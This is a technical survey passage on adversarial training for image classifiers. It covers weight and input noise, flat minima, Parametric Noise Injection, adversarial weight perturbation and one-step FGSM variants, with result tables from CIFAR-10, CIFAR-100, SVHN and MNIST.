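The gradient has far more jumps under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because it can jump whenever any single weight crosses zero. This makes the argument more relevant to the usual image experiments, but the jumps are also harder to avoid. In linear regression with $d$ weights, the probability that noise of size $\xi$ lands within $\zeta$ of the jump at zero is of order $(\zeta/\xi)^d$ for an $\ell_2$ attack. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the probability of landing too close to any zero weight is of order $d\zeta/\xi$. Ignoring constants, these probabilities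 are about $10^{-20}$ and 10% for ten weights and a margin $\zeta$ of one-hundredth of the noise size. A network with millions of weights would need an extremely small margin, and with it an extremely small learning rate.

The assumption of Gaussian inputs matters more for the jumps at perfect fits than for the jump at zero. Together with a condition on the targets, it ensures that, for any permitted weights, few examples have a prediction error close to zero. A network that memorises its training set is unlike this setting, because it fits many examples almost exactly at once.

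Xing and colleagues prove one result for neural networks. It covers a network with one hidden layer of many units, where training updates only that layer and starts from very small weights. In this regime, called lazy training, each weight moves so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The theorem also assumes that the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise.

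CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the square of the input dimension to be small compared with the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and each has 3,072 dimensions, the square of which is 9.4 million. The theorem also sets the learning rate times the number of steps to $\log\log n$, which is 2.4 for this dataset, but in a standard 200-epoch run with batches of 128, the learning rates summed over all steps come to about 4,100. The narrower gap that Xing and colleagues measured after adding noise to a deep network on CIFAR-10 is therefore experimental evidence that does not follow from their theorems.

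## Random noise on the weights

The smoothness argument for weight noise concerns points where the gradient jumps, and its proofs cover only simple models. An older argument, based on the curvature of the loss, applies to deep networks too, though only approximately. It explains why small random changes to the weights have so little effect.

### Noise as a penalty on curvature

As before, let $R_S(\theta)$ be the average training loss under attack, and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. For a small shift $\zeta$,

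$$R_S(\theta+\zeta) \approx R_S(\theta) + \nabla R_S(\theta)^\top \zeta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\zeta^\top H \zeta.$$

Now average over Gaussian noise $\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$. The linear term disappears because the noise has mean zero. In the quadratic term, only the squares of the individual components remain, and each has average $\sigma^2$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_S(\theta+\zeta) \approx R_S(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

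where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the total curvature over all directions. Training with weight noise therefore minimises the loss plus a penalty on curvature, without ever computing $H$. Doubling $\sigma$ makes the penalty four times as large.

The formula fails where the gradient jumps, but the penalty is even larger there. In the one-weight regression from the smoothness argument, with noise of 0.1, the jump adds 0.08 to the average loss at the minimum and ordinary curvature adds 0.0125.

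The same expansion shows the weakness of random noise. A random shift of length $r$ raises the loss by about $\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{d}$, which depends on the average curvature over all $d$ directions. A shift of the same length along the most sharply curved direction, whose curvature is $\lambda_{\max}$, raises the loss by $\frac{r^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$. If a few directions curve sharply and millions are nearly flat, the random shift hardly changes the loss.

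### Flat minima and robust overfitting

Low curvature should help on new data because the training loss and the test loss form slightly different surfaces over the weights. If training ends in a narrow valley, a small difference between the surfaces can make the test loss much higher than the training loss, whereas the same difference has little effect in a wide valley.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, linked robust overfitting to a sharper loss surface. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured how the loss under attack changed when they moved the weights in a random direction. Until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, the surface was flat and the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets was small. The surface then grew steadily sharper as the gap widened. By the end of training,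 robust accuracy was 84% on the training set and 43% on the test set. Earlier studies had found no clear link because they reused adversarial examples made for the original weights, whereas Wu and colleagues generated new ones for every shifted set of weights.

Flatness correlates with a smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy, but this doesn't establish causation, and flatness isn't sufficient for robustness. Among the methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss surface and the smallest gap, yet other methods had higher robust test accuracy. The early-stopped model had only about 60% robust accuracy on the training set, so its robust test accuracy was modest despite the small gap.

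PAC-Bayes theory turns the picture into a bound. It considers a network with random weights and compares their distribution with a prior, a distribution chosen before training. Let $e_S$ and $e_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the error rates under attack on the training set and on new data. For weights $\theta$ with added noise $u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$ and a prior of the same width centred on zero, the bound is

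$$\mathbb{E}_u\, e_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta+u) \le e_S(\theta) + \big[\mathbb{E}_u\, e_S(\theta+u) - e_S(\theta)\big] + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{p}\Big)},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-p$ over the choice of training set. The term in square brackets measures sharpness. Wu and colleagues set $\sigma$ in proportion to the length of $\theta$, which makes the last term a constant, and conclude that sharpness controls the gap.

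However, the last term of the bound is very large. If the noise vector is $\gamma$ times as long as the weight vector, then $\|\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2 = d/2\gamma^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. With 11 million weights, 50,000 images and $\gamma = 1$, the last term is 42, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. At $\gamma = 0.005$, a value Wu and colleagues use in training, it is over 8,000. The bound also applies to the network with noise on its weights, whereas the finished model is normally used without noise. It therefore gives a reason to prefer flat minima but guarantees nothing about a network of this size.

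### The scaling objection

The main objection to the flatness argument is that curvature depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes the curvature.

For a network with one weight $a$ in its first layer and one weight $b$ in its second, the squared loss on an input of 1 with a target of 1 is $(ab-1)^2$. The weights $a=b=1$ and $a=10$, $b=0.1$ both fit the target exactly and compute the same function. The trace of the Hessian $H$ at a perfect fit is $2a^2+2b^2$, which is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to both weights raises the average loss by about 0.02 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Rescaling the weights can make any such network look sharp without changing its predictions, so the trace alone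 can't determine how well the network generalises.

Scaling the noise to the weights removes this problem. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 10% of that weight's size, it raises the average loss by 0.02 in both cases. Fixed-size noise has another drawback in networks with batch normalisation. Their outputs do not change when the weights before a normalisation step all grow by the same factor, so larger weights can weaken the effect of the noise. Most of the methods below therefore set the noise relative to the size of the weights in each layer or filter.

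### Parametric Noise Injection

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the amount of noise. In each layer $l$, they replace every weight $w$ by

$$\hat w = w + c_l\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s_l^2),$$

where $s_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $c_l$ is a trainable noise scale that starts at 0.25. Each forward pass draws new noise, both in the attack and in the weight update. The training loss gives equal weight to clean and adversarial images. Gradient descent adjusts $c_l$ along with the weights, using the derivative

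$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c_l} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat w_i}\,\eta_i.$$

The curvature expansion predicts that the noise will disappear. The noise raises the average loss by about $\frac{1}{2}c_l^2 s_l^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_l)$, where $H_l$ is the part of $H$ for layer $l$, and gradient descent can reduce this increase by shrinking $c_l$. In ordinary training of a ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, all the noise scales indeed fell below 0.01.

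In adversarial training, the noise scales were between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five of the 20 layers and below 0.04 in the others. One possible reason is that fresh noise disrupts an adversarial image prepared under different noise, so the optimiser can lower the adversarial loss by keeping some noise. This explanation fits another run, in which He, Rakin and Fan left the noise out of the attack but kept it in the update. One scale grew to 5.9, and robust accuracy was only 18.1%. They attribute the failure to exploding gradients.

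Unlike most regularisers, Parametric Noise Injection keeps the noise on at test time. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with robust accuracy measured against seven-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. "Plain" is adversarial training without noise, and the last two columns give results for the noise-trained network with its noise switched off.

| Network | Plain, clean | Plain, robust | Noise on, clean | Noise on, robust | Noise off, clean | Noise off, robust |
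|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8 | 39.1 | 84.9 | 45.9 | 85.5 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 85.6 | 42.1 | 85.9 | 43.5 | 86.4 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9 | 40.8 | 84.7 | 48.5 | 86.0 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5 | 40.1 | 86.8 | 46.3 | 87.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 85.8 | 42.0 | 86.0 | 46.7 | 87.0 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 86.3 | 43.1 | 86.2 | 46.1 | 86.8 | 39.1 |
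| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 87.5 | 46.1 | 87.7 | 49.1 | 88.1 | 43.8 |

Robust accuracy was 1.4 to 7.7 points higher than in plain adversarial training for all seven networks when the noise was left on at test time. When the noise was used only during training, as a regulariser, robust accuracy was lower than in plain adversarial training for six of the seven, by up to 7.5 points, and clean accuracy was slightly higher for all seven. If the plain networks were trained only on adversarial images, the clean images in the noise method's loss could partly explain both the lower robust accuracy and the higher clean accuracy.

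He, Rakin and Fan also tried adding noise to the inputs and to the outputs of each layer. On the ResNet-20, adding noise to the weights gave the highest robust accuracy while the noise was on and the lowest once it was turned off.

### Why noise at test time can mislead

Noise at test time can raise measured robust accuracy by weakening the attack. At each step, PGD computes a gradient for one random version of the network, but the next step and the final test use other versions. Part of each gradient therefore applies only to a version that is no longer in use.

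Suppose, for example, that the gradient for one pixel has a consistent part of size 1 and a random part with standard deviation 2. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is correct in 69% of draws. With steps of 2/255, seven steps move the pixel about 5/255 in the harmful direction on average, whereas exact gradients would reach the limit of 8/255 in four. Running more steps helps only partly, because wrong steps keep pulling the pixel back and its average position settles at about 6.4/255.

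The remedy is to average the gradient over $K$ draws of the noise before each step:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_{\theta+\zeta_k}(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Averaging reduces the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. With $K=20$, the value Croce and Hein used, the sign in the example is correct 99% of the time, but the attack takes 20 times as much computation.

He, Rakin and Fan argue that their gains do not come from weakened gradients. Their method passes five standard checks. For example, PGD beats a one-step attack, and a large enough radius brings accuracy down to zero. Adversarial images made on a noisy ResNet-18 also fooled a plain one about as often as images made on the plain one fooled the noisy one. When they lengthened the attack to 100 steps, accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training. But the pixel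 example would produce the same plateau, so this test can't rule out a weakened attack. None of their white-box tests averages the gradient over the noise.

Testing with the noise switched off doesn't show how robust the noisy network is either, because it tests a different network from the one that would be in use. The true robust accuracy of the noisy ResNet-20 could be well above 31.6%. An attacker can also exploit a random network's variability by trying repeatedly. If the network classifies an adversarial image correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row, so an attacker allowed ten attempts will usually succeed.

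### The CIFAR-10 experiment of Xing and colleagues

Xing and colleagues used the same trainable noise to test their stability theory. They trained a WideResNet-34-1, a deep but narrow network, for 100 epochs and repeated each set-up five times. The noise scales started at 0.1. Their theory also requires noise on the inputs, and they counted data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) as input noise.

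Some of their runs used TRADES, which Rice and colleagues also tested. It trains on

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the network's predicted probabilities are for the clean and the attacked image. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness.

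The table gives robust accuracies and gaps in per cent or percentage points. The $\ell_2$ radius is 0.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255.

| Training and attack | Augmentation | Weight noise | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, $\ell_2$ | No | No | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| Plain, $\ell_2$ | Yes | No | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
| Plain, $\ell_2$ | Yes | Yes | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
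| Plain, $\ell_\infty$ | No | No | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Plain, $\ell_\infty$ | Yes | No | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain, $\ell_\infty$ | Yes | Yes | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
| TRADES, $\ell_2$ | No | No | 91.4 | 51.6 | 39.9 |
| TRADES, $\ell_2$ | Yes | No | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| TRADES, $\ell_2$ | Yes | Yes | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

Adding weight noise to augmentation narrowed the gap in all three comparisons. The change is at least six times its standard error each time, so it is not an accident of the random seeds. The next table splits each change into lost training accuracy and gained test accuracy:

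| Training and attack | Narrowing of the gap | Lost training accuracy | Gained test accuracy | Share from the test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, $\ell_2$ | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Plain, $\ell_\infty$ | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 37% |
| TRADES, $\ell_2$ | 6.2 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 72% |

For plain adversarial training, over 60% of the narrowing in the gap between training and test accuracy came from a worse fit to the training set. Xing and colleagues do not consider the change in test accuracy significant in this case, and say they aimed to narrow the gap without sacrificing test performance. TRADES was the only method for which most of the narrowing came from higher test accuracy.

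The rows without augmentation make the gap look even less useful as a measure of success. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, adding both augmentation and noise to plain training cut the gap from 41.7 to 14.6 points, but final robust test accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with neither.

Even the gains in test accuracy are uncertain, because the paper doesn't state whether the noise was on during testing. On the ResNet-20, having the noise on or off during testing changed robust accuracy by 14 points, several times the largest gain here. The table also has no clean accuracies and no separate results for the best and last checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether noise changed the course of robust overfitting or only the final result.

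### Random against worst-case perturbation

The curvature expansion suggests replacing the random shift with one that raises the loss as much as possible. Wu and colleagues do this with adversarial weight perturbation, which changes the training step as follows:

1. Attack the images with ten-step PGD, as usual.
2. Compute the gradient $g_l$ of the batch loss with respect to the weights $\theta_l$ of each layer, and shift the layer uphill by $v_l = \gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$.
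3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights $\theta+v$ and apply it to the original weights $\theta$.

The update has the same form as with weight noise, but $v$ replaces the random $\zeta$. The size $\gamma$ is relative to each layer's weights, which addresses the scaling objection. Finding $v$ takes one more forward and backward pass than the eleven in ordinary ten-step training, which should add about 9% to the training time. Wu and colleagues measured about 8%.

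They tested the method with a PreAct ResNet-18 on three datasets. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent under 20-step PGD, with radii of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$.

| Dataset and norm | Plain, best | Plain, last | Perturbed weights, best | Perturbed weights, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.4 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.8 | 44.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
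| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.2 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 66.9 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.2 | 65.9 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 41.3 | 35.3 | 45.6 | 44.7 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the drop in robust accuracy from the best to the last checkpoint shrank to less than one point. Robust overfitting persisted on SVHN, where the drop under the $\ell_2$ attack grew from 1.8 to 4.8 points. Even so, the last checkpoint trained with weight perturbation beat the best checkpoint trained without it in all six combinations of dataset and attack. The method therefore improves on early stopping, which none of the remedies tested by Rice and colleagues did without extra data.

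Perturbing the weights also improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-34-10, it rose from 52.6% to 54.0% for plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES. Clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.6% for plain adversarial training but rose from 84.7% to 85.4% for TRADES.

Wu and colleagues also compared this method with random weight perturbation on CIFAR-10, training with sizes $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 2. Worst-case shifts clearly improved robust test accuracy at sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. Random shifts of up to 0.3 barely improved it, and those of 0.6 or more lowered robust accuracy on both the training and test sets. A random shift as large as the weights flattened the loss surface only about as much as a worst-case shift of 0.005.

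The expansion can explain this 200-fold difference. If we ignore the gradient, a random shift must be $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\, d/\mathrm{tr}(H)}$ times as long as a worst-case one to raise the loss equally. A factor of 200 would mean that the loss curves 40,000 times as much in the sharpest direction as in the average one, which is plausible in a network with 11 million directions. A random shift long enough to affect the sharp directions disturbs all the others so much that the network can no longer fit its training data.

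This comparison is the most direct evidence on weight noise as a training-only regulariser, and it is unfavourable. It also casts doubt on the gains that Xing and colleagues measured. The noise scale $c_l$ in Parametric Noise Injection is nearly equivalent to $\gamma$, because both are relative to the typical size of a layer's weights. Xing and colleagues started $c_l$ at 0.1, which is in the range where Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from random shifts. However, the networks differ greatly in size, and random noise may be more effective in a small one.

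### Noise size and convergence in ordinary training

The same problem occurs in ordinary training, without adversarial examples. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared random weight noise with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss, much as adversarial weight perturbation does. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a random shift had to be roughly 100 times as long as SAM's to raise the training loss by the same amount.

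They describe a trade-off between generalization and convergence. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $\kappa$-smooth, averaging it over noise of size $\sigma$ makes it $\min\{L/\sigma, \kappa\}$-smooth, so more noise can give a smoother loss. But noise also keeps training from settling. For a learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, Li and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ steps is at most

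$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{B\log T}{\sqrt{T}} + 2\kappa^2\sigma^2 d,$$

where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $T$. Longer training shrinks the first two terms but not the third, which grows with the square of the noise.

The theorem is too loose to help choose a noise level. The guaranteed smoothness improves only when $\sigma$ exceeds $L/\kappa$, and the third term is then larger than $2L^2 d$. The squared gradient norm of an $L$-Lipschitz loss is at most $L^2$, so the bound is uninformative at every noise level that improves the guaranteed smoothness.

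The practical remedy is to mix two gradients in each update, one computed with noise and one without. Weighting the two equally cuts the noise terms in the bound to a quarter of their size, which allows larger noise. The table gives test accuracies on unaltered images, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 96.10 | 78.10 | 76.62 |
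| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 96.56 | 80.48 | 77.15 |
| Random noise | 96.01 | 80.21 | 76.77 |
| Random noise, mixed gradients | 96.58 | 81.18 | 77.82 |

Random noise alone performed worse than sharpness-aware minimisation on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it did no better than SGD. Mixing in the noise-free gradient matched sharpness-aware minimisation on CIFAR-10 and beat it on the other two. The mixed method processes two batches per update, which could account for some of the gain. But when a refined version of the method used one batch for both gradients on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell only from 81.38% to 81.14%.

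These results may not carry over to adversarial training, where random noise also has less of a practical advantage. In ordinary training, sharpness-aware minimisation doubles the computation, while random noise adds almost none. When each update already includes a ten-step attack, shifting the weights uphill takes only 8% more time, so random noise saves very little time.

### Randomized Adversarial Training

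Instead of sampling noise, a method can calculate its average effect. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, apply this idea to TRADES. They expand the network's output $g_x(\theta)$ for an image $x$ around the noise-free weights:

$$g_x(\theta+u) \approx g_x(\theta) + \nabla g_x(\theta)^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top \nabla^2 g_x(\theta)\,u.$$

Comparing the expansions for a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$ produces three penalties:

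- The zeroth-order term compares the outputs themselves, which is the TRADES penalty.
- The first-order term compares the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights.
- The second-order term compares their second derivatives.

In the curvature expansion, the first-order term averaged to zero. Here it survives because the method penalises a distance between two outputs. With squared distance, for example,

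$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(\nabla g_x^\top u - \nabla g_{x'}^\top u)^2\big] = \sigma^2\,\|\nabla g_x - \nabla g_{x'}\|^2.$$

The penalty is small when a small change to the weights shifts the outputs for the clean and the adversarial image in the same way.

For each batch, the method draws one noise vector with a standard deviation of about 0.01 and runs a ten-step attack on the noisy network. It then computes the clean loss and the penalties at the noise-free weights. The TRADES penalty has a coefficient of 6, and the first- and second-order terms have coefficients $\eta$ and $\eta/2$.

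Jin and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to present the three penalties as an upper bound on the average loss under noise. However, they apply the inequality to sums instead of averages, and for sums it can fail. With squared distance, for example, two differences of 1 add up to 2, whose square is 4, but their separate squares add up to only 2. The penalties are therefore better understood as a heuristic.

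The table gives accuracies in per cent for a WideResNet-34-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255, with and without the first- and second-order terms.

| Dataset and base method | Clean, base | Clean, with both terms | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.65 | 85.98 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation | 85.17 | 86.12 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
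| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.22 | 62.93 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation | 60.38 | 64.71 | 28.6 | 30.2 |

In every row, clean accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The first-order term alone gave at least three-quarters of the robust gain. The benefit varied on other architectures. Adding the two terms to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 47.8% for a MobileNetV2, but only from 44.3% to 44.4% for a VGG16.

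Jin and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.4 points over three runs, so the gains in the table probably aren't due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. On a PreAct ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose and fell irregularly between 48.4% and 50.3% as $\eta$ increased from 0.05 to 0.4. For the best of these settings, the paper gives 50.3% in one place and 50.8% in another. All the results are for the best checkpoint, so they don't show whether the method prevents the fall in robust accuracy late in training.

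The derivative terms raised the time per epoch by 42%, from 1,666 to 2,362 seconds, and doubled the memory use. Adversarial weight perturbation gave TRADES a larger gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 while adding 8% to the time, although the table shows that combining the two methods helps further. It is also unclear how much the noise contributes, because the baselines have neither the noisy attack nor the derivative penalties. The penalties contain no random numbers, so they could be added to TRADES without any noise.

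## Random noise on the inputs

Most experiments on input noise use one-step adversarial training, which needs much less compute than PGD training but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of all robustness to PGD attacks. Adding noise to the images can prevent this, but the evidence that it also reduces robust overfitting is much weaker.

### The one-step attack and the random start

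FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

If the loss were linear in the input, no perturbation within the radius could raise it more. Each batch needs two forward-backward passes, compared with eleven in ten-step PGD training.

The collapse occurs when the loss stops being nearly linear around the training images. The loss then peaks sharply between an image and the point FGSM reaches. FGSM misses this peak because it takes a single step, but PGD finds it.

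Wong, Rice and Kolter made the noise part of the attack. Their version, RS-FGSM, starts from a random point inside the radius and clips the result:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha_x\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and the step size $\alpha_x$ is usually $1.25\epsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that this fails at larger radii, argued that the random start helps only because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances. Their own remedy, GradAlign, makes the loss more linear by adding the penalty

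$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty is zero if the input gradient has the same direction at the image and at a random point nearby. Training with it requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes it about three times as expensive as FGSM training.

### Noise before the attack

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, separated the noise from the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, treats noise as data augmentation:

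1. Draw $\eta$ uniformly from $[-k,k]^d$, with $k = 2\epsilon$ by default, and set $x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta$.
2. Attack the noisy image with one step of size $\alpha_x = \epsilon$, $\;x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \alpha_x\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x_{\text{aug}}), y)$.
3. Update the weights on $x_{\text{adv}}$ without clipping it back towards $x$.

Clipping confines the noise and the attack together to the same small radius. If $\epsilon$ is 8/255 and the noise has already moved a pixel up by 6/255, an attack that pushes it further up can add only 2/255 after clipping. If the noise doesn't affect the sign of the gradient, a step of size $\epsilon$ contributes on average $0.75\epsilon$ after clipping when $k=\epsilon$, $0.5\epsilon$ when $k=2\epsilon$ and $0.25\epsilon$ when $k=4\epsilon$. As the noise grows, the training examples therefore become more like images with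 random noise and no attack. De Jorge and colleagues measured this drop in the attack's contribution and found that clipping lowered robust accuracy more as the noise grew.

Without clipping, the attack always takes its full step. Half of the pixel values then differ from the original by more than $\epsilon$, and some by as much as $3\epsilon$. The average squared length of the perturbation is $d(k^2/3 + \alpha_x^2)$, so a typical N-FGSM perturbation is about 53% longer than an FGSM one, while an RS-FGSM perturbation is about 11% shorter. N-FGSM prevents the collapse at radii where RS-FGSM fails, so shortening the perturbation cannot be the only way noise helps.

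Longer perturbations alone don't explain the success either, because FGSM without noise still ended at 0% robust accuracy with a larger step. The next table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 for different amounts of noise.

| Noise $k$ | Step $\epsilon$ | Step $1.25\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\epsilon$ | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| $\epsilon$ | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| $2\epsilon$ | 48.1 | 49.8 |

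Too little noise allows the collapse, but once there is enough to prevent it, doubling the amount hardly changes robust accuracy. If the noise steadily improved performance on new images, its effect would be more gradual. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results as uniform noise.

### N-FGSM against GradAlign and PGD

The main experiments used a PreAct ResNet-18, trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 epochs on SVHN. The table gives clean and robust accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy was measured against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

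| Dataset and radius | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust | GradAlign, clean | GradAlign, robust | Ten-step PGD, clean | Ten-step PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.6 | 48.1 | 81.9 | 48.1 | 80.7 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 71.5 | 36.4 | 73.3 | 34.5 | 71.2 | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 63.2 | 27.7 | 61.3 | 26.6 | 62.1 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 54.9 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 25.8 | 54.8 | 28.6 |
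| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 37.9 | 14.3 | 38.9 | 13.6 | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 89.6 | 45.6 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 89.7 | 54.0 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 81.5 | 26.1 | 84.0 | 23.6 | 80.1 | 37.7 |

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy in every row, by up to 2.5 points, but its clean accuracy was lower in all but one. RS-FGSM reached 46.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but fell to zero at 10/255 and above. Ten-step PGD training was more robust throughout, leading N-FGSM by 2 to 5 points on the CIFAR datasets and by over 11 points on SVHN at 12/255.

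AutoAttack gave the same ranking but lower accuracies. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM had 44.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, compared with 44.1% and 18.4% for GradAlign. At 16/255, the PGD test overstated N-FGSM's robustness by almost 9 points.

N-FGSM takes about as long as FGSM, so it trains about three times as fast as GradAlign. De Jorge and colleagues describe ten-step PGD as needing ten times as much computation as N-FGSM. That is true of the attack alone, but with the weight update included, PGD needs eleven pairs of forward and backward passes and N-FGSM needs two, a ratio of 5.5.

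On ImageNet, N-FGSM had only a small advantage over a random start (RS-FGSM). At a radius of 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.1% for N-FGSM, 16.5% for RS-FGSM and 0.1% for FGSM. N-FGSM used a modified learning-rate schedule there, which did not help the other two methods.

### A learned noise layer

The idea of adding noise before FGSM without clipping is older than N-FGSM. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, had already used it with $k=\epsilon$. They also added a noise layer in front of the network that learns how much noise each pixel should get. For an image $x$, it outputs

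$$x' = x + e^{s/2} \odot z, \qquad s = w \odot x + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The trainable weights $w$ and biases $b$ determine the logarithm $s$ of the noise variance. Nothing in the loss rewards noise, so training could simply remove it, much as ordinary training did with Parametric Noise Injection. Schwinn and colleagues argue that background pixels barely affect the classification, so they produce small gradients and their noise stays close to its initial level. In their example images, the layer blurred the background and left the main object visible.

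They tested each network with 50-step PGD and with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, so it still works when the true gradient is uninformative. The table gives accuracy (%) after one-step training with unclipped noise, both with and without the learned layer.

| Dataset | Layer | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 77 | 50 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 66 | 57 | 65 |
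| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 85 | 64 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Yes | 82 | 67 | 78 |
| MNIST | No | 98 | 54 | 23 |
| MNIST | Yes | 98 | 60 | 77 |

On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the networks without the layer showed gradient masking, which PGD alone would not have revealed. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 64% under PGD but only 3% under SPSA, even though training included unclipped noise.

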